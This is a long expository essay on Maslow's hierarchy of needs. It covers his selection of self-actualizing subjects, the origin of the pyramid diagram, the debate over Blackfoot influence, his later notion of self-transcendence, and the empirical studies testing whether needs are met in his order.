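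People who have never gone hungry may undervalue food. Maslow describes a man who gives up his job rather than lose his self-respect but, after starving for six months or so, may be willing to take the job back even if it means losing that self-respect. He also describes martyrs, who give up everything for an ideal. He suggests that people whose needs were met early in life, especially in the first two years, develop a strength of character that helps them bear deprivation later.

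The remaining exception makes the theory hardest to test. Maslow said his claim concerned what people *want* when they lack two things, and that they might not act on that want. So a researcher who sees a hungry man share his bread to keep a friend has not refuted the theory. Asking the man what he wants may not help either, because Maslow also held that basic needs are mostly unconscious.

His account of martyrs has a similar problem. He said that having needs satisfied early in life helps people to endure hunger, but that being long used to hunger helps too. A hunger striker therefore fits the theory whether they grew up in comfort or half-starved. Maslow admitted that nobody knew how to balance the two tendencies.

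The theory can still be tested despite the exceptions, but they limit what a test can show. Maslow claimed that most people have the needs in roughly this order, so one martyr does not refute him. A large sample could, if the researchers decide beforehand how to measure a need and who counts as an exception. If they identify "innately creative" people only by seeing who paints while hungry, they can explain away any result that contradicts the theory. The story of the man who gave up his job is more useful because it implies that people who sacrifice a lower need for a higher one should tend to regret it as the months pass, which is a prediction with a rough time frame.

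### How Maslow chose his self-actualizing people

Self-actualization was especially hard to study because Maslow thought few people had achieved it. According to Compton, he screened 3,000 college students and found only one he could use immediately as an example. He drew most of his examples from acquaintances and historical figures. He was fairly sure that Thomas Jefferson and, in his last years, Abraham Lincoln had achieved it. He considered Albert Einstein, Eleanor Roosevelt and the philosopher Baruch Spinoza "highly probable" cases, and thought Beethoven and Freud fell somewhat short.

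Maslow began with the everyday idea of an admirable, healthy person and refined it into a definition. He picked people who fitted it and people who did not, studied both groups, and revised the definition based on what he found. He then dropped some subjects, added others, and repeated the process. Living subjects tended to freeze up or laugh when he told them what he was studying, so he began observing them almost secretly.

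Critics object that Maslow chose people he admired and then reported that they were admirable. Doctors also refine the definition of a disease by going back and forth between definition and cases, but they can often check the result against a blood test or the course of the illness. Maslow had mainly his own judgement. The circularity in his method is most serious for the hierarchy. He selected people partly because they had satisfied their needs for safety, belonging, love and respect, or in a few cases had "conquered" those needs, so their lives cannot show that self-actualization depends on meeting the lower needs first.

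Maslow knew that he was lifting himself by his "axiological bootstraps", axiology being the study of values. Compton defends him by arguing that nobody can study well-being without deciding what counts as living well, so the fair question is whether researchers state their values openly. He adds that people in many societies admire Maslow's examples, whose values resemble those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that Maslow had values, but not to the charge of circularity, because wide agreement that Lincoln was admirable does not show how he became so.

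Evidence that does not depend on whom the researcher admires would help more. Maslow reported from an informal experiment that his subjects predicted events more accurately than other people, a claim that researchers could check. Later psychologists built questionnaires to measure self-actualization, and Compton cites studies in which high scorers had more self-esteem and optimism and less anxiety and depression. These correlations support a link between the traits Maslow described and good mental health, but they do not show that meeting lower needs produces the traits. Many of the respondents were also university students, whom Maslow thought too young to be self-actualizing.

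The charge that Maslow's ideal belongs to one culture is harder to answer. All eighteen people he names in *Self-Actualizing People* were American or European, and only two were women. Compton points to Harriet Tubman and Frederick Douglass as evidence of a more varied sample, but neither is on that early list. Alex Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society, finds "individualistic exceptionalism" in Maslow's language. In reply, a letter in The Psychologist's *More on Maslow* (2018) traces his later account of self-actualization to the time he spent in 1938 with the Blackfoot, an Indigenous people of North America. Compton also notes that Maslow's subjects were hardly selfish, since they mostly worked on problems outside themselves and cared about humanity. But a person can serve others and still prize independence from their opinion, as Maslow thought his subjects did. Compton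 concedes that the theory rests on a Western picture of the self as autonomous and directed from within.

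## How the hierarchy became a pyramid, and the level Maslow added later

Most people know Maslow's theory as a pyramid with food at the bottom and self-actualization at the top. Bridgman, Cummings and Ballard (2019), in *Who Built Maslow's Pyramid?*, searched for the drawing in his books, articles and published diaries, and in his papers at an archive in Akron, Ohio, but did not find it. They also contacted people who had known Maslow or his work, who had assumed that he came up with the pyramid but couldn't remember him presenting it.

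### From psychology to management

The management theorist Douglas McGregor brought the hierarchy to business readers. In a 1957 talk, he credited Maslow and warned that he himself was overgeneralizing and ignoring important qualifications. He sent the text to Maslow, who told him he had done "a very fine job". The American Management Association then sent its 30,000 members a version that left out the credit and the warning. McGregor also changed the labels, renaming love needs "social" needs. Many textbooks still attribute that word to Maslow, though he didn't use it.

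McGregor did not draw the hierarchy as a pyramid. In 1957 Keith Davis, who wrote a widely used management textbook, drew it as a right-angled triangle cut into steps, with an executive in a suit raising a flag at the top. Three years later a consulting psychologist, Charles McDermid, published what is probably the first pyramid, in a magazine article called "How Money Motivates Men". He advised managers to use it to assess their employees' needs and adjust pay accordingly, to get the most motivation at the lowest cost. McDermid did not cite Davis, but he called the top level "self-realization", as Davis had. Maslow and McGregor used other terms, so Bridgman and colleagues suspect that McDermid had seen Davis's drawing.

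Writers often described Maslow's hierarchy as a ladder until the 1980s, when the pyramid became the usual image. By then more students were taking business courses, and publishers were producing textbooks full of diagrams for them. The pyramid was easy to remember and to set questions on. Bridgman and colleagues think the shape explains much of the theory's popularity, though they admit this is hard to prove.

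### What the picture changed

Maslow thought most people have partly met all five sets of needs, but the lines across the pyramid make it look as if each person is on one level at a time.

Bridgman and colleagues also blame McGregor for the idea that a satisfied need stops motivating people. McGregor did write in 1960 that such needs, for practical purposes, "exist no longer". But this criticism is too generous to Maslow, who had said much the same in 1943. McGregor left out Maslow's view that people rarely satisfy a need completely. A need can also return. A man who loses his job may start worrying about safety again, but the pyramid doesn't show that people move down as well as up.

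Maslow set no end point for personal growth, but the pyramid's peak also suggests one. The narrow top fits his view that few people become self-actualizing, but in business it came to look like the top of a company. The organizational theorist Chris Argyris wrote in 1964 that rewards related to self-actualization went mainly to upper management, researchers, and some engineers and salespeople. Maslow had said in a 1958 lecture that a first-rate soup is more creative than a second-rate painting, and he thought that raising children could be creative too.

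Bridgman and colleagues prefer a ladder to the pyramid. A climber has hands and feet on several rungs at once and can go down as well as up, and more rungs can be added. The ladder is an improvement, but it still puts the needs in one fixed order and doesn't show how fully a person has met each one. A bar chart of Maslow's made-up percentages for the average citizen would show that better. According to Sosteric, in *Eupsychian Theory I* (2025), Maslow came closest to proposing a shape with a metaphor of nested boxes, which he used to warn against simple lists of needs.

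Maslow lived for ten years after McDermid's article, and Bridgman and colleagues found no sign that he ever objected to the pyramid. The reason may be that, according to his diaries, he was often ill and short of money and felt that psychologists undervalued him, while managers admired him and paid him to speak. He did complain in 1965 that organization theorists were using his ideas for short-term profit, so perhaps the pyramid bothered him less than that did.

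The psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman reports in Scientific American's *Who Created Maslow's Iconic Pyramid?* that a former student remembered Maslow showing a slide of the pyramid in class at Brooklyn College. Maslow had moved to Brandeis University by 1957, so such a slide would be older than McDermid's pyramid. But this is one secondhand memory, and nothing in the archive supports it.

### Did the hierarchy come from the Blackfoot?

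In the summer of 1938 Maslow spent about six weeks with the Siksika, a Blackfoot nation, on their reserve in southern Alberta. Some people believe he took the hierarchy from them. TEDNA's *Maslow's hierarchy connected to Blackfoot beliefs* says Cindy Blackstock, a professor and member of the Gitksan First Nation, believes Maslow was "stuck on his developmental theory" until he learned of Blackfoot beliefs. In *Maslow Got It Wrong*, Ravilochan wrote that Maslow had "borrowed and misrepresented" Siksika teachings. A revised version of the essay, Resilience's *The Blackfoot Wisdom that Inspired Maslow's Hierarchy* (2021), says only that they "may have" inspired him.

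The visit itself is well documented. *Blackfoot Education* (Lawrence, 2025) describes how Maslow arrived with two other researchers and a letter of introduction from the anthropologist Ruth Benedict. Children were coming home from residential schools without knowing how to behave in their own community, and the elders wanted the visitors to record the ceremonies for later generations. The other two agreed, but Maslow kept to his own research on dominance and sexual behavior and asked very personal questions. According to the Kainai scholar Ryan Heavy Head, an interpreter warned the group that the community would ask them to leave if the questions continued.

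Even so, Maslow was impressed. In an unpublished manuscript from 1939, he estimated that 70 to 80 percent of the Blackfoot were more secure than the most secure 5 percent of his own society. He attributed this to the way they raised children. He had watched adults let a small boy struggle with a door until he got it open, and then praise him for persevering. The percentages are unreliable because Maslow depended on translation and used a test he had written for college students.

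Lawrence argues that Maslow's visit to the Blackfoot was the basis of his later theory. Maslow had been studying dominance before he went. By 1942 he was publishing on security, self-esteem and motivation, and he published the hierarchy in 1943. The timing is consistent with Lawrence's argument, but Maslow had other reasons to change direction. Bridgman and colleagues point to December 1941, when he watched a parade of veterans and resolved to develop a psychology that would help bring peace. They found nothing in his writings to suggest that he borrowed the hierarchy. They also argue that he could not have taken the pyramid from the Blackfoot if he never drew one. This counts against the story that he copied the shape of a tipi, but he could still have borrowed the ideas.

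In *Reconsidering Maslow and the hierarchy of needs from a First Nations' perspective*, Bear Chief, Choate and Lindstrom (2022) reject the story because they do not recognize the hierarchy as Blackfoot thought. Roy Bear Chief is a Siksika elder, and the team interviewed two others. The elders described life as a circle with the child at the center. In their account, the community meets all the child's needs together, and the child is self-actualized at birth. If the elders of 1938 held the same view, Maslow could hardly have learned from them that needs come in a fixed order or that self-actualization comes last.

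Heavy Head, whom Bear Chief and colleagues also interviewed, thinks Maslow got much of his idea of a fully developed person from the Siksika, because Maslow had not believed that most of a community could be so secure. But he says that he and his colleague Narcisse Blood never proposed a Blackfoot model behind the hierarchy. The scholars Kenneth Feigenbaum and Rene Anne Smith think Heavy Head and Blood overstate the influence. Lawrence objects that scholars who deny a Blackfoot origin rely almost entirely on non-Blackfoot sources. A fire at a Kainai college destroyed most of the material that Heavy Head and Blood had studied, which makes the dispute harder to settle. Heavy Head's claim fits the surviving evidence best, since Maslow clearly admired how secure the Siksika were, but no known document shows that they gave him an order of needs.

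### Beyond self-actualization

Koltko-Rivera (2006), in *Rediscovering the Later Version of Maslow's Hierarchy of Needs*, argues that Maslow changed the top of the hierarchy late in life, and by 1969 had placed self-transcendence beyond self-actualization. Self-transcendence means being moved by ends beyond the self, such as a cause or another person's good. A self-actualizing pianist wants to become as good as she can, while a self-transcending one may practise just as hard but does it for the music, and is delighted when somebody else plays it better.

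Maslow used "transcendence" for many things. In a passage reproduced by Sloww, a website of book summaries, he applies it both to losing oneself in concentration and to identifying with values so closely that they become part of the self. He also came to distinguish brief, ecstatic "peak" experiences from a calmer "plateau" experience. Buckler (2025), in *Maslow's greatest critic was... Maslow*, describes the plateau as a serene, voluntary experience that includes an acceptance of death. Maslow developed the idea in the nineteen months between a nearly fatal heart attack and the one that killed him in 1970.

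In his essay "Theory Z", which Sloww also excerpts, Maslow divided self-actualizing people into those who had transcendent experiences ("transcenders") and those who were "merely healthy". He had earlier listed both Eleanor Roosevelt and Albert Einstein as probable self-actualizers, but now he put Roosevelt among the merely healthy and Einstein, tentatively, among the transcenders. He suspected that transcenders were in some ways less happy, because human stupidity saddened them.

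Maslow also reported important transcendent experiences in people who were not self-actualizing. This complicates adding a sixth level to the pyramid, because a level that people can reach without the fifth is not really above it. Koltko-Rivera makes a good case that Maslow thought self-actualization was incomplete as the top of the hierarchy, but the case that self-transcendence has to come after self-actualization is weaker.

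Maslow called the desires for truth, beauty, justice and similar values "metaneeds". People pursue these values for their own sake, but Maslow thought people also fall ill without them, as Scientific American's *What Humans Could Be* explains. These illnesses included cynicism and a sense that life is meaningless. He believed metaneeds emerge only after people have met their basic needs. Farmer, in *Misinterpretations and Misconceptions of Maslow's Theory*, treated metaneeds as a level above self-actualization before Koltko-Rivera made his case.

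Textbooks mostly kept the earlier version. They tend to cite the 1943 paper and *Motivation and Personality*, and Maslow died before he could write a full account of the later one. Self-actualization was also well established by then. Compton cites a survey in which 82 percent of 33 introductory psychology textbooks mentioned it. Sosteric adds that "transcendence" sounds religious, which makes many Western academics uncomfortable.

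Sosteric thinks the standard picture leaves out much more than self-transcendence. It omits the desires to know and understand, and Maslow's later additions, such as needs for beauty and power. It also omits the society around the person, although Maslow wrote that good people generally need a good society to grow up in. Sosteric is right about these gaps but exaggerates when he says psychologists have completely ignored the desire to know, since some textbooks add it as an extra level.

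In place of the pyramid, Sosteric proposes a circle of seven essential needs, with five sets of basic needs in the outer ring. All of them are essential, and none has to wait for another. The circle is closer to what the Siksika elders describe, and Sosteric calls it "Indigenous-rooted". But it gives up the claim that hunger can push other needs aside, which is the most distinctive part of Maslow's theory and the easiest to test. (Psychologists who redrew the pyramid in 2010 kept an order of needs.)

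### Can a person need something beyond the self?

It seems odd to call self-transcendence a need. A woman who campaigns for prisoners' rights because she would otherwise feel empty appears to be looking after herself, but if she campaigns only for the prisoners' sake, it is hard to see why she needs to.

The puzzle comes from confusing the campaigner's motive with what is good for her. A father may look after his daughter purely for her sake and still be worse off if he had nobody to care for. In the same way, the campaigner can act for the prisoners while needing, for her own health, to care about something besides herself. She doesn't necessarily need this particular campaign, which is one satisfier among many. A satisfier can also be terrible, as when a suicide bomber acts for a cause beyond himself, so people's need for a cause would not make every cause worth serving.

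The campaigner's need may also depend on how separate she is from other people to begin with. *From Self-Transcendence to Collective Transcendence* (2022) examines whether transcendence is personal or belongs to a community and its culture. The Siksika elders say a child belongs to a "we" from the start, and someone raised that way may have much less of a separate self to get beyond.

Self-transcendence is a basic need only if everyone would suffer serious harm without it. Maslow relied largely on his own judgement of who seemed ill, which is weak evidence for a claim about everyone. The claim also depends on what counts as an end beyond the self. If loving a child counts, nearly everyone may need self-transcendence, but Maslow's hierarchy already included a need for love. If only devotion to something like justice or truth counts, many people seem to live well without it.

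## Tests of whether needs are met in Maslow's order

Researchers began testing Maslow's hierarchy systematically in workplaces only in the mid-1960s. Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed the results in *Maslow Reconsidered* (1976), still the best-known review. Ten studies using factor analysis and three that asked people to rank their needs only partially supported the hierarchy. Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, did not support the claim that meeting one need activates the next.

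### Do people have five sets of needs?

Factor analysis finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. If people who care a lot about friends also care a lot about family, the two questions belong to the same group, or factor. Five factors matching Maslow's five sets of needs would support his list, but the studies in the 1976 review mostly failed to find them because many questions belonged to several factors at once. Rauschenberger's doctoral dissertation, *The Development and Test of a Markov Chain Model* (1978), adds that the overlapping needs were mostly not even adjacent in the hierarchy. Barling's *A Critical Review of the Application of Maslow's Motivation Theory in Industry* (1977) describes a study of 380 managers in which only the esteem and autonomy needs matched Maslow's categories.

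Even if factor analysis found five distinct factors, it would not show the order of the needs. Replication Index's *Maslow's Hierarchy of Needs* points out that factor analysis depends on differences between people, whereas Maslow made a claim about what comes first in nearly everyone. If everyone in a sample wanted food more than friends by exactly the same margin, factor analysis would not detect that preference.

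Failing to find five factors is also fairly weak evidence against five needs. People who are well fed are often safe too, so their answers about food and safety may go together even if the needs are distinct. The result also depends on which questions researchers ask. Rauschenberger adapted four questions for each of three needs from an existing questionnaire, and the answers fell into three clear groups.

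### Does the lowest unmet need dominate?

None of the ranking studies in the 1976 review produced Maslow's order, according to Replication Index. In a more recent online sample, 943 people ranked relationships first and the other four needs in Maslow's order. In 2023, the average ranking from a class of 129 students at the University of Toronto Mississauga did match his order. More than 40 percent of the students ranked physiological needs first, and more than 40 percent ranked self-actualization last.

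Replication Index calls the students' answers the strongest evidence so far for the theory, which is too generous. The exercise comes from a textbook that discusses Maslow, so the students may have known the expected answer. Most of them presumably had enough to eat, so Maslow would have expected them to be preoccupied with love or esteem. They probably ranked food first because they knew they would die without it.

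Rauschenberger suggests checking whether each person's ranking of needs fits the pattern Maslow's theory predicts. Someone driven mainly by love should rank love first, then the neighboring needs, safety and esteem, and put food and self-actualization last. A hungry person should give a different order, so averaging everyone's rankings hides the pattern.

Barling reports a 1973 survey in which Backer interviewed urban Xhosa workers in South Africa. Seventy percent were concerned mainly with physiological needs, 18 percent with esteem, 9 percent with security, 2 percent with affiliation and 1 percent with self-actualization. Maslow would expect a large share of poor people to be concerned mainly with physiological needs. The 18 percent concerned with esteem fit his theory only if they had already met their needs for security and affiliation, which is hard to establish by asking people about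 their current concerns.

In a 1971 study, Wofford found that higher needs were related to job satisfaction even among people whose lower needs were unmet. This suggests that higher needs motivate people before lower needs are met, though a need can affect people's job satisfaction without being their strongest motive.

Trexler and Schuh came closest to testing deprivation directly. In 1971 they gave a questionnaire to 103 naval volunteers in the first, fifth and ninth weeks of training, when the volunteers were presumably losing familiar comforts. A group of psychology students served as a comparison. The volunteers moved down the hierarchy, as Maslow would predict. Barling treats the result as tentative because the researchers used the same questionnaire three times and did not report its reliability. Almost any theory of motivation would also predict that exhausted recruits want sleep,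 so the result does little to support Maslow's order in particular.

### Does meeting one need activate the next?

Douglas Hall and Khalil Nougaim published the first well-known longitudinal test in 1968. They followed 49 managers at one company for five years and scored their answers to open-ended interview questions for safety, affiliation, achievement and esteem, and self-actualization. When a manager's satisfaction at one level rose from one year to the next, the need above it tended to become stronger, as Maslow's theory predicts, but the correlations were low.

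Hall and Nougaim also compared managers whose incomes had risen more with those whose incomes had risen less. Needs for achievement, esteem and self-actualization grew in both groups. If satisfaction had caused this growth, it should have occurred mainly in the first group, which reported more satisfaction by the end. Hall and Nougaim concluded that managers' concerns change with career stage, from keeping the job early on to achieving something later. Barling later looked for these career stages in South Africa and did not find them either.

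The study is weak evidence for any conclusion. The sample was small, and the interviews were not designed to measure Maslow's needs. Two coders scored the interviews separately, and their agreement was only 0.59 for the strength of needs and 0.55 for satisfaction, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then settled the final scores by discussion.

Edward Lawler and Lloyd Suttle tried a more structured test in 1972, giving questionnaires to people in two organizations and retesting one group after six months and the other after a year. They predicted that people who were satisfied at one level would later care less about that need and more about the next one up. At any one time, people who felt more secure cared slightly more about belonging. But satisfaction at the start did not significantly predict what people cared about later, and this result matters most for Maslow's theory. Lawler and Suttle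 thought a year might be too short. They also suspected that people might have only two levels of need, though their study could not really test this.

### Alderfer's three levels

The psychologist Clayton Alderfer responded to such problems by making the hierarchy less strict. In a theory he set out in 1969 and expanded in 1972, he proposed three kinds of need. Existence needs are bodily and material. Relatedness needs concern relationships with other people, including their respect. Growth needs combine self-actualization with the self-respect that comes from achievement. Alderfer thought satisfying a lower need strengthens the next one but is not a precondition for it. He also thought people who are frustrated in meeting a higher need turn back to a lower one, so someone who cannot make friends at work may start to care more about pay.

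Alderfer tested these ideas at a factory, a bank, two college fraternities and several other organizations. Rauschenberger reviewed the results for the four predictions about order:

| Alderfer's prediction | Correlations tested | Statistically significant | Significant in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying existence needs strengthens relatedness needs | 28 | 9 | 0 |
| Satisfying relatedness needs strengthens growth needs | 19 | 5 | 3 |
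| Frustrating relatedness needs strengthens existence needs | 28 | 9 | 9 |
| Frustrating growth needs strengthens relatedness needs | 14 | 3 | 3 |

Alderfer predicted that people would want relatedness more once their existence needs were met, but every significant correlation had the opposite sign. His prediction that people would want existence needs met more when their relatedness needs were unmet had the most support. But he tested it by comparing people at a single time, and caring mostly about money may itself cause poor relationships. He later dropped two of his four predictions and narrowed the others.

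Rauschenberger then tested Alderfer's and Maslow's theories on 547 people who had recently left high school in the American Midwest. They answered three questionnaires, ten months apart, about the job they would like to have. They rated the importance of four existence items (such as good pay), four relatedness items (such as trust between colleagues) and four growth items (such as learning new skills).

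If one need dominates each person, people who score high on one need should score low on the others. If exactly one of *k* needs is strong in each person and people are spread evenly across the needs, the correlation between any two needs is −1/(*k* − 1), or −0.25 for five needs. Rauschenberger assumed that hardly any of the graduates were driven by hunger, which leaves four needs and a correlation of −0.33. The actual average correlation was +0.53, meaning that people who cared more about pay also tended to care more about colleagues and growth.

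Rauschenberger called the positive correlations between needs a severe disconfirmation of Maslow. They count against the idea that one need suppresses the others, but some people rate everything as important, and this alone can make the correlations positive. Rauschenberger's own analysis assumed that people's mood on a given day affected all their answers. Maslow also expected most people to have several partly met needs at once, and described total domination by one need only in extreme cases.

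Existence needs had the lowest average importance rating, at 13.35 out of 16, compared with 14.34 for relatedness and 14.46 for growth. This counts against one explanation Alderfer could give for the positive correlations, that people go on rating a need as important after they have satisfied it. If they did, existence needs should have had the highest average rating, because everyone would have reached that level.

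Rauschenberger also looked for people moving up the hierarchy. At the start, 52 graduates rated existence needs clearly above relatedness needs. If they were moving up, the number of these graduates who still did so should have kept falling. It fell to 12 after ten months but rose to 17 after twenty. Ordinary inconsistency in questionnaire answers could explain most of these changes, and Rauschenberger concluded that the graduates' needs had hardly changed.

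This is weaker evidence against Maslow than it seems, because Rauschenberger asked how important each need was to the graduates, not how well they had met it. If their pay and security had not improved much in twenty months, Maslow would not have expected their needs to change.

### The order in which countries make progress

In *Testing Maslow's Hierarchy of Needs*, Hagerty (1999) applied the theory to 88 countries, using annual data from 1960 to 1994 that covered all five needs. He found that countries tended to make progress in Maslow's sequence, and that they did not have to slow their progress in one area to speed it up in another. Louis Tay and Ed Diener later found that individuals in 123 countries also tend to meet basic and safety needs first.

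This is the best support for Maslow's order, but it shows what countries achieve first, which may not be what their people want first. A poor country may be able to feed its people long before it can pay for universities.

### Do higher needs matter more for happiness?

Maslow also claimed that meeting higher needs brings deeper happiness. Méndez and Rojas (2024), in *Change in Maslow's hierarchy of basic needs*, examined this claim with survey data from 38,560 Mexican adults, collected in 2014. They chose 14 survey measures to stand for the five needs and calculated how much each need helped to explain differences in life satisfaction:

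| Need, in order of entry | Additional variation explained |
|---|---|
| Love and belonging | 28.7% |
| Esteem | 6.5% |
| Physiological | 1.8% |
| Safety | 1.4% |
| Self-actualization | 0.1% |

Together, the five needs explained only 38.5 percent of the variation in life satisfaction, and love and belonging accounted for about three quarters of that.

The figure for self-actualization is misleadingly small because the method counts only what each need adds to the needs already entered, and self-actualization was entered last. Its correlation with life satisfaction was 0.428, so on its own it would have explained about 18 percent of the variation (0.428 squared). Most of that overlapped with what esteem explained. In Méndez and Rojas's first factor analysis, esteem and self-actualization formed a single factor, and they separated the two only by running a second analysis on the five measures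 in that factor. Their results show that belonging predicts life satisfaction well, but not that self-actualization is unimportant.

Belonging's lead may also be partly due to how the needs were measured. People rated their satisfaction with their social, affective and family lives from 0 to 10, and used the same scale for life as a whole, so anyone who tends to give high ratings would do so for both. The researchers measured physiological needs by food shortages, how often people ate certain foods, and whether they owned goods such as a refrigerator, a microwave and a car.

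The same difference affects another result. Only 18.1 percent of the sample scored high on physiological needs, compared with 77.9 percent on self-actualization. This apparent reversal of Maslow's order does not show that more Mexicans had fulfilled their potential than had enough to eat, because owning a car and a computer raised the physiological score, while a person could score high on self-actualization by feeling that life had a purpose.

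Pawsey, Cramer and DeBlock (2023), in *Life satisfaction and Maslow's hierarchy of needs*, used data on 69,000 people in 48 nations to examine how well the five levels predict life satisfaction. They expected, for example, that people who were more satisfied with their health and finances would be more satisfied with life. A theorist who put all needs on one level would expect the same, so this kind of test cannot show much about whether needs are met in Maslow's order.

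### How far Maslow's defenders can get

Maslow's defenders can reasonably object to how the studies measured needs. Most of the workplace studies used a version of the psychologist Lyman Porter's questionnaire, which, as Barling notes, leaves out physiological needs. Only one of the six questionnaires that Wahba and Bridwell examined covered all five of Maslow's needs. *Maslow and the motivation hierarchy* (2013) developed measures of all five from Maslow's definitions. But these measure only how satisfied people are, and a test of prepotency also has to measure what they want.

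The samples are a bigger problem. Maslow's strongest claim was about people who lack food, safety, love and esteem all at once. He expected them to crave food most, but few salaried managers lack all four. Employees can also meet their needs outside work. Someone with a large, close family may care little about making friends at the office, and researchers using a job survey could mistake this for a weak need for love.

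Many of the studies also tested the textbook version of the theory, in which people fully satisfy one need before pursuing another. Evidence against that version does not refute Maslow's own.

These complaints explain how researchers could have missed a real effect, but they are not evidence that it exists. They also weaken the case for using the theory in management, its most popular application. If lower needs dominate only when people are severely deprived, the hierarchy is of little help to a manager whose staff are well fed and reasonably secure.

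### What a proper test would look like

To test prepotency properly, researchers would have to study people with at least two unmet needs. They might recruit older people who live alone, feel lonely and cannot afford enough food, but who are safe at home, since Maslow would otherwise expect the need for safety to emerge next. They could randomly assign people to receive meals, regular visits, both or neither for several months, and give everyone both afterwards. The meals would have to come without company, because a friendly delivery driver would also address the need for companionship.

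The researchers would then repeatedly measure what people want. They could offer groceries, an outing with other people, and a course leading to a respected certificate, and record how long each person will work at a dull task to earn each one. Rankings would not work, because when food falls in a ranking, something else has to rise, even if people want it no more than before. Well-fed people also have more energy and may work harder for any reward, so the researchers should include one that meets none of these needs, such as a souvenir mug, for comparison.

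If Maslow is right, people who receive meals should start working longer for the outing, and only later for the certificate. People who receive visits should not work much longer for groceries. If meals reduce the effort people make for food and change nothing else, the needs operate independently. If visits increase the desire for food as much as meals increase the desire for company, any severe lack can weaken other wants, and hunger has no special priority.

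## Need fulfilment and well-being across countries

Few salaried managers go hungry, but an international survey can reach people who lack food and the other things Maslow put first. The best-known study of this kind is *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), by the psychologists Louis Tay and Ed Diener. They used answers that 60,865 people in 123 countries had given to the Gallup World Poll. Tay and Diener asked whether people who have met their needs also have higher subjective well-being, which covers how people rate their lives and how they say they feel. They did not examine what people want.

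### Six needs in 123 countries

Tay and Diener measured six needs: food and shelter, safety, social support and love, respect and pride, mastery, and autonomy. Gallup's interviewers had asked yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether people had enough money for food or had somebody to count on in trouble. Tay and Diener used the answers to score each need as met or unmet.

They compared these scores with three measures of well-being. For life evaluation, people imagined a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible, and said which step they were on. The other two measured positive feelings, such as enjoyment, and negative feelings, such as worry and sadness.

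| Measure of well-being | Variation explained by the six needs | Needs most closely associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Life evaluation | 13% | Food and shelter |
| Positive feelings | 23% | Social support and love, respect |
| Negative feelings | 10% | Food and shelter, respect, autonomy |

The needs explained 13 percent of the variation in life evaluation. Food and shelter accounted for 63 percent of that, or about 8 percentage points. The pattern was broadly similar across world regions.

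These percentages are modest, but people at the two extremes of need fulfilment rated their lives very differently. Among those who had met none of the six needs, 82 percent rated their lives poorly, at step 5 of the ladder or lower. Even among those who had met all six, only 14 percent rated their lives close to ideal, at step 9 or 10.

Tay and Diener also found that people rated their lives more highly in countries where other people's needs were met, even after accounting for how well their own needs were met. Diener concluded that life satisfaction is "not just an individual affair", according to the University of Illinois press release *Researchers look for ingredients of happiness around the world*.

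Food and shelter may matter so much for life evaluation partly because the survey question asks people to rate their lives on a ladder. In *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 1,581 British adults different versions of the question and asked them to describe the top of the scale. With the original wording, 17.3 percent of the words people used concerned power or money. Without the ladder and the words "bottom" and "top", the figure was about 7 percent.

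A plainer question than Cantril's ladder might therefore have given friendship more weight. In *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder*, Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026) compared the ladder with a question about how satisfied people are with life as a whole, in 22 countries. Satisfaction had an average correlation of 0.46 with the quality of people's relationships, against 0.36 for the ladder. The correlations with financial and material security were nearly equal, at 0.34 for satisfaction and 0.33 for the ladder. The ladder seems to capture too little about other parts of life, rather than too much about money.

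### Do people meet the needs in order?

To look for an order, Tay and Diener used an item response model, a technique that exam designers use to work out which questions are hardest. Here each need takes the place of an exam question, and meeting the need counts as a correct answer. In a common version, the model works like this:

1. It gives each person an overall level of need fulfilment, *θ*, based on which needs they have met.
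2. It gives each need a difficulty, *b*, which is the level at which a person has an even chance of having met it.
3. It gives each need a slope, *a*, which says how sharply that chance rises as the overall level rises.

The chance that a person has met the need is then 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))). Plotting this chance against *θ* gives an S-shaped curve for each need. If everyone met their needs in Maslow's order, the food curve would lie above the safety curve at every value of *θ*, the safety curve above the love curve, and so on.

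When two needs have different slopes, their curves cross, and the order then depends on the person's overall level. Suppose that food and respect both have a difficulty of −1, but food has a slope of 2 and respect a slope of 1 (these are made-up figures):

| Overall level of need fulfilment | Chance of having met the need for food | Chance of having met the need for respect |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 27% |
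| −1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 98% | 88% |

Among people who are doing fairly well, more have enough food than have respect, as Maslow would expect, but among the worst off, more have respect than have enough food.

Tay and Diener's curves crossed and showed only a weak tendency towards Maslow's order. The order among the social and psychological needs was fairly similar from country to country, but whether people had met their needs for food, shelter and safety depended heavily on where they lived. That makes sense, because someone in a poor and violent country can't set up a working police force or lower the price of grain by themselves, but they can still make friends and earn their neighbors' respect.

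Even a perfect order would have supported Maslow only indirectly, because the model compares different people at one time and, like the earlier studies of whole countries, shows what people get first rather than what they want first.

### How Maslow could be "largely correct"

Tay and Diener found that each need seemed to make its own contribution to well-being, whether or not people had met the others. If prepotency were strict, love would do little for the well-being of someone who is starving, because its benefit would depend on having food. Statisticians call this kind of dependence an interaction, and interactions between needs explained about 1 percent or less of the differences in well-being between individuals.

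That figure is weaker evidence against Maslow than it looks. Suppose that love adds a full point to a fed person's rating on the ladder and nothing to a hungry person's, which would be the strictest possible form of prepotency. Suppose also that one person in ten is hungry, half of both groups have love, and ratings have a standard deviation of two points. The interaction between hunger and love would still explain only about 0.6 percent of the variation (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, divided by 2²), because so few people are hungry. With three hungry people in ten, it would explain about 1.3 percent.

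According to the University of Illinois, fulfilling social needs and the need for self-actualization was associated with enjoying life, even among people who lacked the basics. Diener also reported that people can have good relationships and a sense of self-actualization before they have fully secured food and safety. Maslow allowed for needs that are partly met, so he could have accepted some of this, but it is much harder to reconcile with his description of a hungry man who forgets about everything except food.

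Diener nevertheless called Maslow's theory "largely correct", meaning that in cultures all over the world, people who have met the needs on Maslow's list are happier. That supports the list, but he presented the findings about the order of needs as a departure from the theory. Max-Neef and most other people who believe in universal needs could accept the same list without any hierarchy, so the part Diener found correct is not unique to Maslow.

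### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

Maslow began with clinical experience. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who developed self-determination theory, arrived at a shorter list of needs mainly through experiments and surveys. They first studied why people do things for their own sake, and noticed, for example, that rewarding people for an activity they already enjoy can make them less interested in it. They came to think that three psychological needs explained such results.

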